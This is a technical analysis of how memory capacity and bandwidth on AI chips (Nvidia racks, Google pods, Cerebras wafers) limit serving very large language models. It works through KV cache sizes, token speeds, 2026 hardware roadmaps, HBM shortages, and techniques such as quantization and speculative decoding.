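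The table gives the time to read only the weights, which is the lowest possible step time for a well-filled batch. For a model that needs several machines, the time is calculated as if each machine stores some of the layers and the machines work in turn.

| Model | Weights | Eight chips (1.54 TB, 64 TB/s) | 72-chip rack (20 TB, 576 TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 22 ms, 46 tokens per second | 2.4 ms, 411 tokens per second |
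| 30 trillion parameters, 4 bits | 15 TB | Needs 10 servers: 234 ms, 4 tokens per second | 26 ms, 38 tokens per second |
| 30 trillion parameters, 8 bits | 30 TB | Needs 20 servers: 469 ms, 2 tokens per second | Needs 2 racks: 52 ms, 19 tokens per second |

K3 barely fits on the eight-chip server. Nvidia lists 372 gigabytes of memory for a pair of its GB200 chips, or 186 each. At that capacity, the server's free space would fall from 136 to 88 gigabytes. K3's 4-bit format also stores a scale factor for each small block of weights, and these could take up most of that space.

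The more important difference is how many users each machine can serve. If every request has 100,000 tokens of context, each needs about 2.5 gigabytes of KV cache. With 136 gigabytes free, the server holds 55 such requests and takes 24 milliseconds per step, so each chip produces about 290 tokens per second. In the same 24 milliseconds, the rack can read the weights and 12.4 terabytes of cache, enough for about 5,000 requests. Each of its chips produces about 2,900 tokens per second, ten times as many as a chip in the server, and each user gets the same speed on both machines.

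A model with 30 trillion parameters would be very slow on eight-chip servers, even if a company bought enough of them. At 4 bits it fits in one rack with 5 terabytes left for KV caches, but it runs at no more than 38 tokens per second. To reach 80 tokens per second, the target speed in Nesov's argument, the rack would have to finish each step in 12.5 milliseconds. It can read 7.2 terabytes in that time, or 14.4 trillion parameters at 4 bits, with no time left for any KV cache. Bandwidth therefore stops this model from reaching the target even though the rack has room for it. (Some techniques produce several tokens per step, which raises all of these speeds.)

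Connecting machines in sequence, called pipelining, lets ten servers hold a model that one can't. But each token passes through them one after another, so the total reading time per token stays the same. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope shows that pipelining doesn't reduce the cache on each chip either. Each of four machines stores the cache for a quarter of the layers, but the company must run four batches at once to keep them all busy, and the two effects cancel. Pope also guesses that each hop between racks adds a few milliseconds per token, though this could be wrong by a factor of ten. To cut the reading time, the chips have to read different parts of the same layer simultaneously, which requires the fast links of a scale-up domain.

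### How close real systems come

These floors assume that the chips always read at full speed and never wait for one another. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia present LIMINAL, a model of decoding that includes the waiting time. They take the longer of the arithmetic and memory times and add a delay for each point at which the chips must combine their results. They assume three such points per layer, with a delay of 1.5 microseconds at each when a group has more than 16 chips.

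The paper's standard chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM, 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 2.25 quadrillion FLOPs per second. For a single user with 128,000 tokens of context, Llama 3 405B runs at 80 tokens per second on 8 of these chips, 271 on 32 and 743 on 128. Going from 8 chips to 128 provides 16 times the bandwidth but only about nine times the speed. The chips have to combine results in each of the model's 126 layers, and on 128 chips this wait takes up 0.57 of the 1.35 milliseconds spent on each token. The same wait per layer would add about 0.4 milliseconds to K3's minimum of 2.4 milliseconds per token on the rack.

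Faster memory therefore has diminishing returns unless communication also improves. Davies and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling bandwidth raised speed a great deal, but increases beyond that added much less because waiting took up more of each step. They concluded that no system with this generation of HBM could give a user 1,000 tokens per second on a large model with a long context.

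The results also show how much the KV cache limits throughput. On 128 chips, DeepSeek-V3 can produce 1.5 million tokens per second in total when each request has 4,000 tokens of context, but only 112,000 when each has 128,000. This thirteenfold drop does not compare equal speeds, because each user gets 17 tokens per second with the shorter context and 41 with the longer one, where batches are smaller. With short contexts and large batches, arithmetic became the bottleneck for DeepSeek-V3. When serving a single user, the chips used 1 per cent or less of their arithmetic capacity.

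LIMINAL leaves out software delays and assumes near-perfect fetching from memory, so its figures are upper limits too. Measurements on real chips are well below them. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four Nvidia H100 chips, with 32 requests of 16,000 input and 2,000 output tokens each. Decoding used only 32 per cent of the chips' peak memory bandwidth. The chips drew 90 per cent of their rated power during prefill but 34 per cent during decoding, because decoding left most of the arithmetic hardware underused.

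They attribute part of the lost bandwidth to the short delay before each operation starts. In separate tests, the H100 reached full bandwidth only on blocks of data larger than about a gigabyte, and most of a model's matrices are much smaller. Spreading a model over more chips or storing it in fewer bits shrinks each chip's share further, so a large machine may lose more of its rated bandwidth than a small one. If K3 also achieved only a third of peak bandwidth, it would run at about 15 tokens per second on the eight-chip server instead of 46. This is only an illustration, since the H100 is an older chip and engineers tune commercial systems heavily.

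Adiletta and colleagues argue that HBM is poorly suited to fast decoding. To read its full memory in one millisecond, a chip would need 1,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per gigabyte of capacity. A stack of HBM3e, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, provides 27. A company that wants faster output has to buy more stacks and leave most of their capacity empty, much as K3 alone would leave 93 per cent of the rack empty at its top speed. Adiletta and colleagues propose attaching much smaller stacks to many small processors. Each stack would have less total bandwidth than an HBM3e stack but far more per gigabyte, 341 gigabytes per second in one version. In simulation, their design produced tokens for a single user of Llama 3 405B 45 times faster than four H100s with the same power. Nobody has built the design yet, and the H100 performs worst when serving a single user.

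### Active and total parameters

Training and serving a model have different bottlenecks. Pretraining is limited mainly by arithmetic, which takes six FLOPs per active parameter per token. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that training a 13-billion-parameter model might also need about 2.5 terabytes of memory for intermediate results, compared with 26 gigabytes for its weights when served. But developers can spread training over thousands of chips, and no user is waiting for the next token.

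Prefill time also depends on active parameters. Each prompt token counts towards the critical batch as a separate request would in decoding, so a 10,000-token prompt is well beyond K3's threshold of 4,200. On the rack, the arithmetic for that prompt would take about 5.8 milliseconds, and reading the weights would take about 2.4 milliseconds. In decoding, by contrast, total parameters and KV cache determine the memory a model needs and, for large batches, the time per token.

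Compute limits the number of active parameters, so the common claim that HBM limits them is misleading. Active parameters appear in neither the capacity condition nor the time floor. In the example with 5,000 users on the rack, K3's arithmetic takes about 3 of the 24 milliseconds. A model with the same total parameters and KV cache could have eight times as many active parameters and decode just as fast, but its prefill and pretraining would need eight times as much compute per token.

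Prices also suggest that arithmetic capacity sits idle during decoding. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope reasons that if output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, memory probably takes about five times as long as arithmetic in decoding. Kimi charges five times as much for K3's output as for new input. In the calculation for 5,000 users, memory takes eight times as long as arithmetic, which is reasonably close to five, given that the price includes an unknown margin.

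HBM limits active parameters indirectly, because a sparser model reaches the memory limit with fewer active parameters. If a company reserves 15 terabytes of the rack's HBM for weights at 4 bits each, it can serve 30 trillion total parameters. That allows 3.75 trillion active parameters at a sparsity ratio (total to active parameters) of 8, and about 1.1 trillion at K3's ratio of 27.

Models with more active parameters also tend to have more layers, and each layer adds to the KV cache, but this effect is fairly weak. The figures in Sankaralingam imply that a request with 128,000 tokens takes about 8 gigabytes of cache in Llama 3 8B and 31 in Llama 3 405B, about four times as much for a model about 50 times the size. Designers can also change the cache without changing the number of active parameters, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done.

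Active parameters determine memory traffic when a machine serves only one or a few users. Davies and colleagues give 52 tokens per second for a single user of DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips, close to what the chips could manage if they read all the weights for every token. The slides by Sankaralingam, which use the same performance model, give 522 tokens per second, almost exactly what eight such chips could manage if they read only the 61 billion parameters that the slides count as active. A company selling very fast output to a few customers therefore gains from a model with few active parameters, though it still needs enough memory for all the experts.

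## How many chips can serve one model, by hardware generation

A company can give a model more memory by buying chips with more HBM or by linking more chips into one scale-up domain. So far, linking more chips has made the bigger difference. A server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips, at 288 gigabytes each, has 2.3 terabytes. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips with only 186 gigabytes each, so one model can use 13.4 terabytes.

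Chips outside the domain help much less, because each domain needs its own copy of the weights. Suppose a company serves Kimi K3, whose weights take 1.4 terabytes, on 72 chips with 192 gigabytes each. If the chips are split into nine separate servers, the nine copies of the weights fill 12.6 of the 13.8 terabytes, leaving 1.2 terabytes for KV caches. A single domain of 72 chips needs only one copy, which leaves 12.4 terabytes, about ten times as much.

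A domain includes only chips connected by fast links. In Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest rack, each chip can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the others over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection within the rack. Nvidia lists the ordinary network between racks at 0.45 terabytes per second per chip, less than a sixth as much.

### What travels between the chips

In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers usually place different experts on different chips. At each layer, the chip that holds a request's KV cache computes attention for the new token. The router then picks the experts, and the chip sends the token's current state, a list of several thousand numbers, to every chip that holds a chosen expert. Those chips run their experts and send back the results, which the first chip must add together before the next layer can start. With many requests in progress, nearly every chip sends data to nearly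 every other, which engineers call an all-to-all exchange. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a comparison of Nvidia's racks, lists this exchange among the operations that benefit from faster NVLink.

For a rough estimate of the traffic, suppose a token's state has 7,000 numbers, and the model has 60 layers and uses 8 experts per token in each. If the chips send states at 8 bits per number and return results at 16, each token causes 168 kilobytes of traffic per layer and about 10 megabytes in all. With 70 requests per chip, each chip sends and receives a combined 1.4 gigabytes per decoding step, which takes about half a millisecond over Vera Rubin's NVLink.

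If the same model spans two racks, with its experts spread evenly, half of this traffic crosses the slower network, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds. With ten racks, nine tenths of it crosses, which takes 2.8 milliseconds. At Nesov's target speed of 80 tokens per second, a step lasts 12.5 milliseconds. Adding 2.8 milliseconds would cut each chip's output by 18 per cent, so the company would pay more per token and users would get slower output. Each crossing also has a fixed delay. If the network adds ten microseconds to each of the two exchanges per layer, a token takes another 1.2 milliseconds.

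Older hardware does much worse. Nvidia's H100 servers, a 2022 design, have eight chips per domain and about 0.1 terabytes per second of network bandwidth per chip. The exchange would take about 13 milliseconds among ten such servers, longer than the time allowed for the whole step.

DeepSeek nevertheless served its V3 model across many small domains. Its smallest decoding unit had 320 chips in 40 servers, although two or three servers could have held the weights. Spreading out the experts let DeepSeek run very large batches. It also hid part of the communication delay by computing for one group of users while another group's data travelled. DeepSeek later reported that its service had an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second, about a quarter of Nesov's target.

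Pipelining, which puts different layers in each domain, avoids most of this traffic. A token's state crosses the slow network only once between one domain and the next, which takes about 14 kilobytes instead of several megabytes. Because the domains work in turn, pipelining may be fast enough with two or three large domains but not with many small ones. To speed up the small ones, the company would have to split each layer across them, and the data exchanged within every layer would cross the slow network.

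### The systems compared

The table counts each package, meaning a processor with its own HBM, as one chip, even if it contains several pieces of silicon. Capacities and bandwidths are the makers' figures or are calculated from their per-chip figures. The power figure for the Vera Rubin rack comes from Hashrate Index, and the one for the Rubin Ultra rack comes from Data Center Dynamics. The table leaves out power for systems without a reliable figure.

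| System (chips in one domain) | HBM | Bandwidth | Time to read all HBM | Power | Announced | In volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server (8) | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 24 ms | 10 kW | March 2022 | 2023 |
| Nvidia B200 server (8) | 1.5 TB | 64 TB/s | 24 ms | 14 kW | March 2024 | 2025 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72) | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 23 ms | about 140 kW | March 2024 | 2025 to 2026 |
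| Nvidia GB300 rack (72) | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 35 ms | about 140 kW | March 2025 | 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack (72) | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 15 ms | 190 to 230 kW | June 2024 | From August 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra rack, 2025 plan (144) | 144 TB | 4,600 TB/s | 31 ms | 600 kW | March 2025 | Planned for late 2027; reportedly 2028 |
| Google Ironwood, small pod (256) | 49 TB | 1,890 TB/s | 26 ms | – | April 2025 | 2026 |
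| Google Ironwood, full pod (9,216) | 1,770 TB | 68,000 TB/s | 26 ms | about 10 MW | April 2025 | 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i (1,152) | 332 TB | 9,900 TB/s | 33 ms | – | April 2026 | Planned from late 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 (144) | 20.7 TB | 706 TB/s | 29 ms | – | December 2024 | 2026 |
| AMD Helios rack (72) | 31 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 22 ms | – | June 2025 | Planned from late 2026 |

Google's domains are by far the largest, but their chips are less directly connected than those in Nvidia's rack, where switches connect every chip to every other. An Ironwood chip links directly to at most six neighbours, so data for a distant expert must pass through other chips. Spreading the experts of a single layer across a full pod of 9,216 chips would therefore be inefficient. Google's capacity figures are best read as an upper limit on what one model can use efficiently.

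Nvidia's product names also make comparison harder. NVL72 originally meant 72 packages linked by NVLink, but each Blackwell package contains two dies (pieces of silicon). In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Blackwell was named wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that he preferred a name with 144 in it. Nvidia therefore counted dies when it announced the Rubin rack as NVL144 and the Rubin Ultra rack as NVL576, although they had 72 and 144 packages.

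In January 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages in its rack names, and the Rubin rack became Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia then reused the other two names with new meanings. NVL144 now means a rack with 144 packages. NVL576 means several racks joined by optical links, as Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, reported from the company's March conference. Anyone who reads "NVL576" in a 2025 forecast as 576 packages will overestimate its memory fourfold.

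### How fast a full domain can run

The reading time in the table is capacity divided by bandwidth. The number of chips cancels out because each chip adds its own memory and bandwidth. A larger domain can therefore serve a proportionally larger model at the same speed, apart from the time the chips spend exchanging data.

This reading time was 24 milliseconds for the H100 and about the same for the B200. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than the B200 but the same bandwidth, so the time rose to 35 milliseconds. Rubin kept that capacity and more than doubled the bandwidth, which cut the time to 15 milliseconds. When its memory is full, a domain can generate at most 42 tokens per second for each user on H100s, 29 on a GB300 rack and 68 on a Vera Rubin rack.

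At 80 tokens per second, each token must be generated within 12.5 milliseconds. In that time, a B200 server can read 0.8 terabytes from memory, a GB300 rack 7.2, a Vera Rubin rack 17.5 and a small Ironwood pod 23.6. The GB300 rack is therefore too slow for a 30-trillion-parameter model with 15 terabytes of 4-bit weights, but the Vera Rubin rack can read those weights in 10.7 milliseconds. The remaining time is enough to read 2.5 terabytes of KV cache, which would hold about 1,000 requests of 100,000 tokens if the model needs as much cache per request as K3 does.

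This leaves little margin. If the chips reach only 70 per cent of their rated bandwidth, reading the weights takes 15 milliseconds and the model can't exceed 65 tokens per second. With 8-bit weights, the model needs two racks and runs at no more than 47 tokens per second if the racks work in turn. A larger model would probably need a larger cache per request too. But by these figures, Nvidia's 2026 hardware can serve a model of this size at a useful speed, provided that storing the weights in 4 bits doesn't reduce quality much.

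Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported on 31 October that Nvidia had lowered the bandwidth specifications of its Vera Rubin hardware. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian report, *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, HBM bandwidth per chip fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3. The rack's total HBM bandwidth fell from 1,580 to 1,400 terabytes per second, while its memory capacity and arithmetic speed stayed the same. The eight-chip Rubin server's memory capacity fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, and its bandwidth fell by 26 per cent.

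An 11 per cent cut in the rack's bandwidth has a much larger effect on very large models. At the original speed, the rack could have read 4.75 terabytes of cache per step after reading the 30-trillion-parameter model's weights, almost twice as much as it can now. The cut therefore nearly halves the number of users the rack can serve at 80 tokens per second.

### The shrinking Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's next large increase in domain memory was supposed to come from Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. In March 2026 Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra package with four dies and a terabyte of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reported that a new rack called Kyber would hold 144 of these packages. The rack would have seven times as much memory as a Vera Rubin rack, and Nesov's forecast for models of around 30 trillion parameters depended on Kyber.

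In July SemiAnalysis, the semiconductor research firm, reported that Kyber would slip by more than a year, to 2028. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, an article by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the delay to a circuit board in the middle of the rack that connects the chips to the switches. Manufacturers were struggling to make the board, which has 78 layers and replaces more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia had also planned to place two ordinary racks back to back as one domain, but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of maintaining it. SemiAnalysis expected the eight-rack NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers because its optical links were not ready for mass production.

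According to the same report, Nvidia cancelled the four-die package and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. Wccftech attributes the change to low manufacturing yields and warping in such a large package, and expects Nvidia to make up the difference by putting more of the smaller packages on each board.

Nvidia responded to the report of a delay by saying "Our roadmap is intact" (Tom's Hardware, 2026), but would not say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that some suppliers in Taiwan thought a delay would have little effect on Nvidia's chip plans or market position. On 17 November, Nvidia again said its roadmap was on track, but the summary of its results did not mention Kyber.

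A shortage of HBM may reduce Rubin Ultra's memory further. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) reports, citing three people with direct knowledge, that at least three versions of the chip have been tested, some with less memory than Nvidia had announced. Some had 192 or 256 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia was moving towards stacks with eight layers of memory instead of twelve. Nvidia has not announced a final design.

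If Nvidia chooses 256 gigabytes per chip, a 72-chip Rubin Ultra rack would have 18.4 terabytes, less than a Vera Rubin rack. A Kyber rack would have 37 terabytes instead of 144. But the chips would read this memory quickly. TrendForce, in an analysis carried by Webull, expects the newest type of HBM to transfer 14 to 16 gigabits per second over each connection. A chip with eight stacks of 2,048 connections each would then read 29 to 33 terabytes per second, so it could read its whole memory in 8 to 9 milliseconds.

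The 30-trillion-parameter model would then fit in a 72-chip rack at 4 bits, with 3.4 terabytes to spare. The chips could read its weights in about 7 milliseconds, so memory capacity would limit the number of users more than bandwidth would. The rack could serve about 1,400 requests at 80 tokens per second, compared with 1,000 on Vera Rubin. With 192 gigabytes per chip, the rack would have only 13.8 terabytes, so the model would not fit.

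### From the first rack to enough racks

Nvidia announced Rubin in June 2024 and said in January 2026 that Vera Rubin was in production. In July, Nvidia announced that CoreWeave was the first AI cloud company to get a rack running and validated. Volume shipments began in August, 26 months after the first announcement, according to *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026). In November, customers could rent racks from Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud, but the racks were scarce.

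Even then, a company can't switch its main product to a larger model until it has enough racks for all of its users. Suppose it has five million requests in progress, each with 100,000 tokens of context. A GB300 rack running K3 can serve about 5,000 of these requests at 41 tokens per second, so the company needs 1,000 racks. A Vera Rubin rack running the 30-trillion-parameter model can serve 1,000, so the company needs 5,000 racks. With fewer, it has to charge more, limit how much each customer can use, or keep a smaller model as its main product.

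Factories take many months to build the thousands of racks in each generation, and construction companies need time to build the data centres and connect their power. A company can use the first racks for reinforcement learning on the model it plans to sell later, while it waits for the rest to arrive.

Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Bernstein analysts put the price of a rack at $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. Dividing the revenue by that price gives about 2,200 racks. The true number could be quite different, since Nvidia sells many of the parts through server makers and receives only some of the final price. The estimate is still well short of the 5,000 racks in the example,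 and many customers share the supply.

Companies have also had very unequal access to large domains. In 2025, most of Nvidia's installed systems were still eight-chip servers with 0.6 to 1.5 terabytes of memory per server. Google could use its own Trillium chips, with about 8 terabytes in a 256-chip domain, and Anthropic could use Amazon's Trainium 2, with 6 terabytes in a 64-chip domain. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

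OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia and had to wait for the Blackwell racks at Abilene and other sites. In October 2025 it also agreed to take a first gigawatt of AMD chips, starting in the second half of 2026. These differences probably affected which companies could sell very large models first, but a company with fewer users needs fewer racks, whichever supplier it uses.

### Memory and packaging in late 2026

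HBM is scarce partly because making it takes so much factory capacity. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. A memory maker that shifts wafers to HBM therefore gives up three to four gigabytes of DDR5 for each gigabyte of HBM it gains.

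By 2026 this trade had become less attractive. The price of server memory had risen so much that it was more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. Memory makers could therefore ask for higher HBM prices for 2027 and sell ordinary memory instead if customers refused. Bernstein expected the HBM in Rubin to triple in price to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM in one Vera Rubin rack would cost about $1.1 million, or 12 per cent of Bernstein's figure for the whole rack.

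TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027, still less than demand. TrendForce (2026) attributes the lower-memory versions of Rubin Ultra to a general memory shortage in 2027, which will limit the wafers available for HBM, and to the trouble memory makers may have producing twelve-layer stacks of the newest type. It believes Nvidia's first priority is faster memory and its second is a larger number of chips. With a fixed supply of HBM, Nvidia could build four times as many chips with 256 gigabytes as with a terabyte. The total memory would be the same, but each domain would have less of it unless Nvidia also linked more chips together. Circuits Assembly reported that other chip developers are adjusting their memory too.

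A company can keep KV caches that it doesn't need immediately in the cheaper memory attached to the processors that manage the AI chips, but this memory is also in short supply. In June TrendForce estimated that Nvidia would receive only about 60 per cent of what it needed. Nvidia responded by halving the capacity of this memory on its Vera Rubin boards.

Chips and HBM also need advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, packages Nvidia's chips with a process called CoWoS. Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units* reports the bank KeyBanc's forecast that Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity would grow by 76 per cent in 2026 and by 29 per cent in 2027. KeyBanc also halved its forecast for Rubin racks to 6,000, but attributed the cut to HBM delays rather than packaging. Packaging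 could become the tighter limit for Nvidia in 2027 if Nvidia's share of HBM grows as fast as total shipments.

The three large memory makers are spending heavily, but much of the money goes into better processes and equipment instead of new factory space. Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* cites TrendForce estimates that in 2026 SK Hynix will spend about $20.5 billion, Samsung $20 billion and Micron $13.5 billion, while total memory output will grow by around 15 per cent. SK Hynix has brought forward a new plant, which starts at only 10,000 wafers a month. Micron's next plant will open in 2027 at the earliest and Samsung's in 2028.

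In August, 권 (2026) reported in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that SK Hynix also plans to double its memory capacity over five years and is developing several versions of HBM with Nvidia. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15 per cent a year. At that rate, HBM output can grow by 50 per cent a year only if manufacturers divert wafers from other kinds of memory or get more bits from each wafer.

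## Ways to serve a larger model with the same memory

HBM will stay scarce for some time, so companies also try to get more out of the memory they have. Engineers can shrink the weights or the KV caches, move idle caches to cheaper memory, or produce more tokens from each read from memory.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits. Scale factors add to the size of 4-bit formats. Nvidia's NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, so it takes 4.5 bits per weight. Nvidia (2026) says the format reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 8-bit weights.

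Kimi K3 uses a similar format called MXFP4, which takes 4.25 bits per weight. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) calculates that K3's weights take 1.49 terabytes in this format, compared with 1.4 at exactly 4 bits. The difference matters for an eight-chip B200 server, which *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports is too small for K3. Rubin chips can also read a 3-bit format, which stores each weight as an index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights. This would reduce K3 to 1.09 terabytes, which would take four Rubin chips instead of about six.

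Small savings have a large effect when the weights take up most of the reading time. Suppose a Vera Rubin rack serves the 30-trillion-parameter model at 80 tokens per second, with 100,000 tokens per request and K3's cache size. It can serve about 250 requests with NVFP4, 630 with MXFP4 and 2,350 with the 3-bit format. (The earlier estimate of 1,000 assumed exactly 4 bits.)

There is less evidence on quality. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that Nvidia's chips served GLM-5.2 more cheaply in 4 bits than Google's chips did in 8, but with some loss of accuracy. On Qwen3.5, Google's chips at 8 bits matched a GB300 rack at 4. The 3-bit format is riskier, and Ibarra and colleagues expect its accuracy to depend on how well engineers fit the tables to each model.

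The gain in speed is easier to measure. In SemiAnalysis' tests with ordinary serving software, GLM-5 reached at most 181 tokens per second for one user at 4 bits and 114 at 8 bits. The two results came from different Nvidia machines, so rounding may not explain the whole difference.

### Smaller caches

Latent attention stores one compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for each head. DeepSeek-V3 uses it, which largely explains why its cache is about a seventh the size of Llama 3 405B's. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token. K3 uses it in 69 of its 93 layers. If all 93 kept a growing cache like the other 24, K3 would need about 95 kilobytes per token instead of 25. But a fixed-size summary can't retain every detail of a long text, so designers usually keep full attention in some layers.

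Sparse attention reduces the time spent reading the cache but doesn't necessarily save memory. A small indexer picks the earlier tokens most relevant to the new one, and the chips read only those, but the whole cache stays in memory. Developers can combine these methods, as DeepSeek did to shrink V4-Pro's cache tenfold.

A developer normally has to train a model with its attention design from the start. Mixed designs also make caches harder to reuse. Quilici and colleagues describe this problem in AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. Each turn repeats the whole conversation up to that point, so a server saves a lot of work by keeping the cache from the last turn. Software can rebuild some kinds of cache from nearby tokens, but not the summary in a linear layer. When the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, began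 saving copies of this summary, throughput rose from 47,771 to 53,004 tokens per second per chip.

### Separate machines and cheaper memory

When the same chips handle prefill and decoding, one user's long prompt can delay other users' output. SGLang's developers tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro by forcing the chips to decode between prefills. Output rose by 141 per cent and the longest gaps between tokens nearly disappeared, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

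Split serving avoids this conflict. One group of chips does the prefill and sends the KV cache to another group, which only decodes. Each group needs its own copy of the weights, so the method uses more memory in total. On AMD's MI355X chips, Quilici and colleagues found that it gave slight gains at high throughput but worse results when users needed fast output.

Moving the caches between groups can also go wrong. With MiniMax M3, the slowest 1 per cent of transfers took at least 27 seconds until engineers merged thousands of small pieces into larger ones, which cut this to an eighth of a second. Another fault, which a speed test alone would have missed, put parts of the cache in the wrong places. In a test with a shared 127,500-token prompt, the model answered 2 of 128 questions correctly before the repair and all 128 afterwards.

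Offloading moves idle caches, such as that of an agent waiting for a program to finish, to the CPU's memory. Nvidia says the link between this memory and its Rubin chips runs at 1.8 terabytes per second. At that speed, returning K3's cache for 100,000 tokens would take about 1.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic to recompute it would take a whole GB300 rack about 58 milliseconds.

The developers of vLLM, another open-source program, measured 82 per cent more output and 47 per cent lower average latency for DeepSeek-V4 with offloading than with recomputing. Offloading matters less when HBM has room. When Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agent sessions on an eight-chip B300 server, 91 per cent of the input was already in HBM and only 1.4 per cent was in ordinary memory. On a B200 server with 196 sessions, the shares were 73 per cent and nearly 20 per cent. On older H200 chips, heavy offloading made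 users wait unreasonably long.

### More from each reading, or a smaller model

In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. The server keeps the predictions up to the first one the large model rejects. It therefore reads the large model's weights only once for several tokens, and with the usual checking rule the quality of the output stays the same. The method requires extra arithmetic, some of it on wrong predictions, so the gain shrinks as batches grow. EAGLE-3, a drafting method from 2025, made output up to 6.5 times faster for single users but raised throughput by only 38 per cent at a batch size of 64.

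If each step yielded two tokens on average, the Vera Rubin rack could take 25 milliseconds per step and still give each user 80 tokens per second. The rack can read its entire HBM in that time, so memory capacity would become the limit. It could then serve about 1,900 requests for the 30-trillion-parameter model instead of 630, assuming it has enough spare compute to check the guessed tokens.

Software limits can prevent the servers that most need speculative decoding from using it. K3 doesn't fit on one B200 server, so engineers had to connect several in a pipeline, and until about August 2026 vLLM couldn't combine pipelining with speculative decoding. As a result, B200 servers performed so badly on K3 that AMD's MI355X, which has more memory per chip, outperformed them.

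In distillation, a company trains a smaller model on text that a larger one has written, then serves the smaller one. In DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model, R1, which has 671 billion total parameters, solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. A dense model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by an intermediate version of R1. A model of the same size solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

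The distilled model needs about a twentieth of R1's memory for weights but nearly as much arithmetic per token, since R1 has only 37 billion active parameters. A company could use distillation to benefit from a model that is too large to sell. The large model must still generate the training examples, but it can do so slowly and in large batches because no customer is waiting. Slow rollouts would still delay the large model's own reinforcement learning.

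### Kimi K3 on Cerebras wafers

Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model in SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. SemiAnalysis puts the bandwidth of one Cerebras system at 21,000 terabytes per second, about 1,100 times that of a Rubin chip. But a wafer has only 44 gigabytes of SRAM. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, October 2026) explains how the company would fit K3 into this space.

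Chieng rounds K3 up to 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take 1.5 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of the 93 layers. The 69 layers with linear attention need no growing cache, so they fit two to a wafer and take up 35 wafers. Each of the 24 layers with full attention gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 gigabytes per wafer for KV caches. The total is 59 wafers.

The weights stay in place, and a request's intermediate results pass from wafer to wafer over Ethernet. Each hop takes about 2 microseconds, and together the hops add roughly 0.12 milliseconds per token. At 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second, the speed Cerebras advertises for such models, the hops take between an eighth and a quarter of the time available for each token. As in any pipeline, the wafers work on different requests at the same time, and each stage can handle a small batch.

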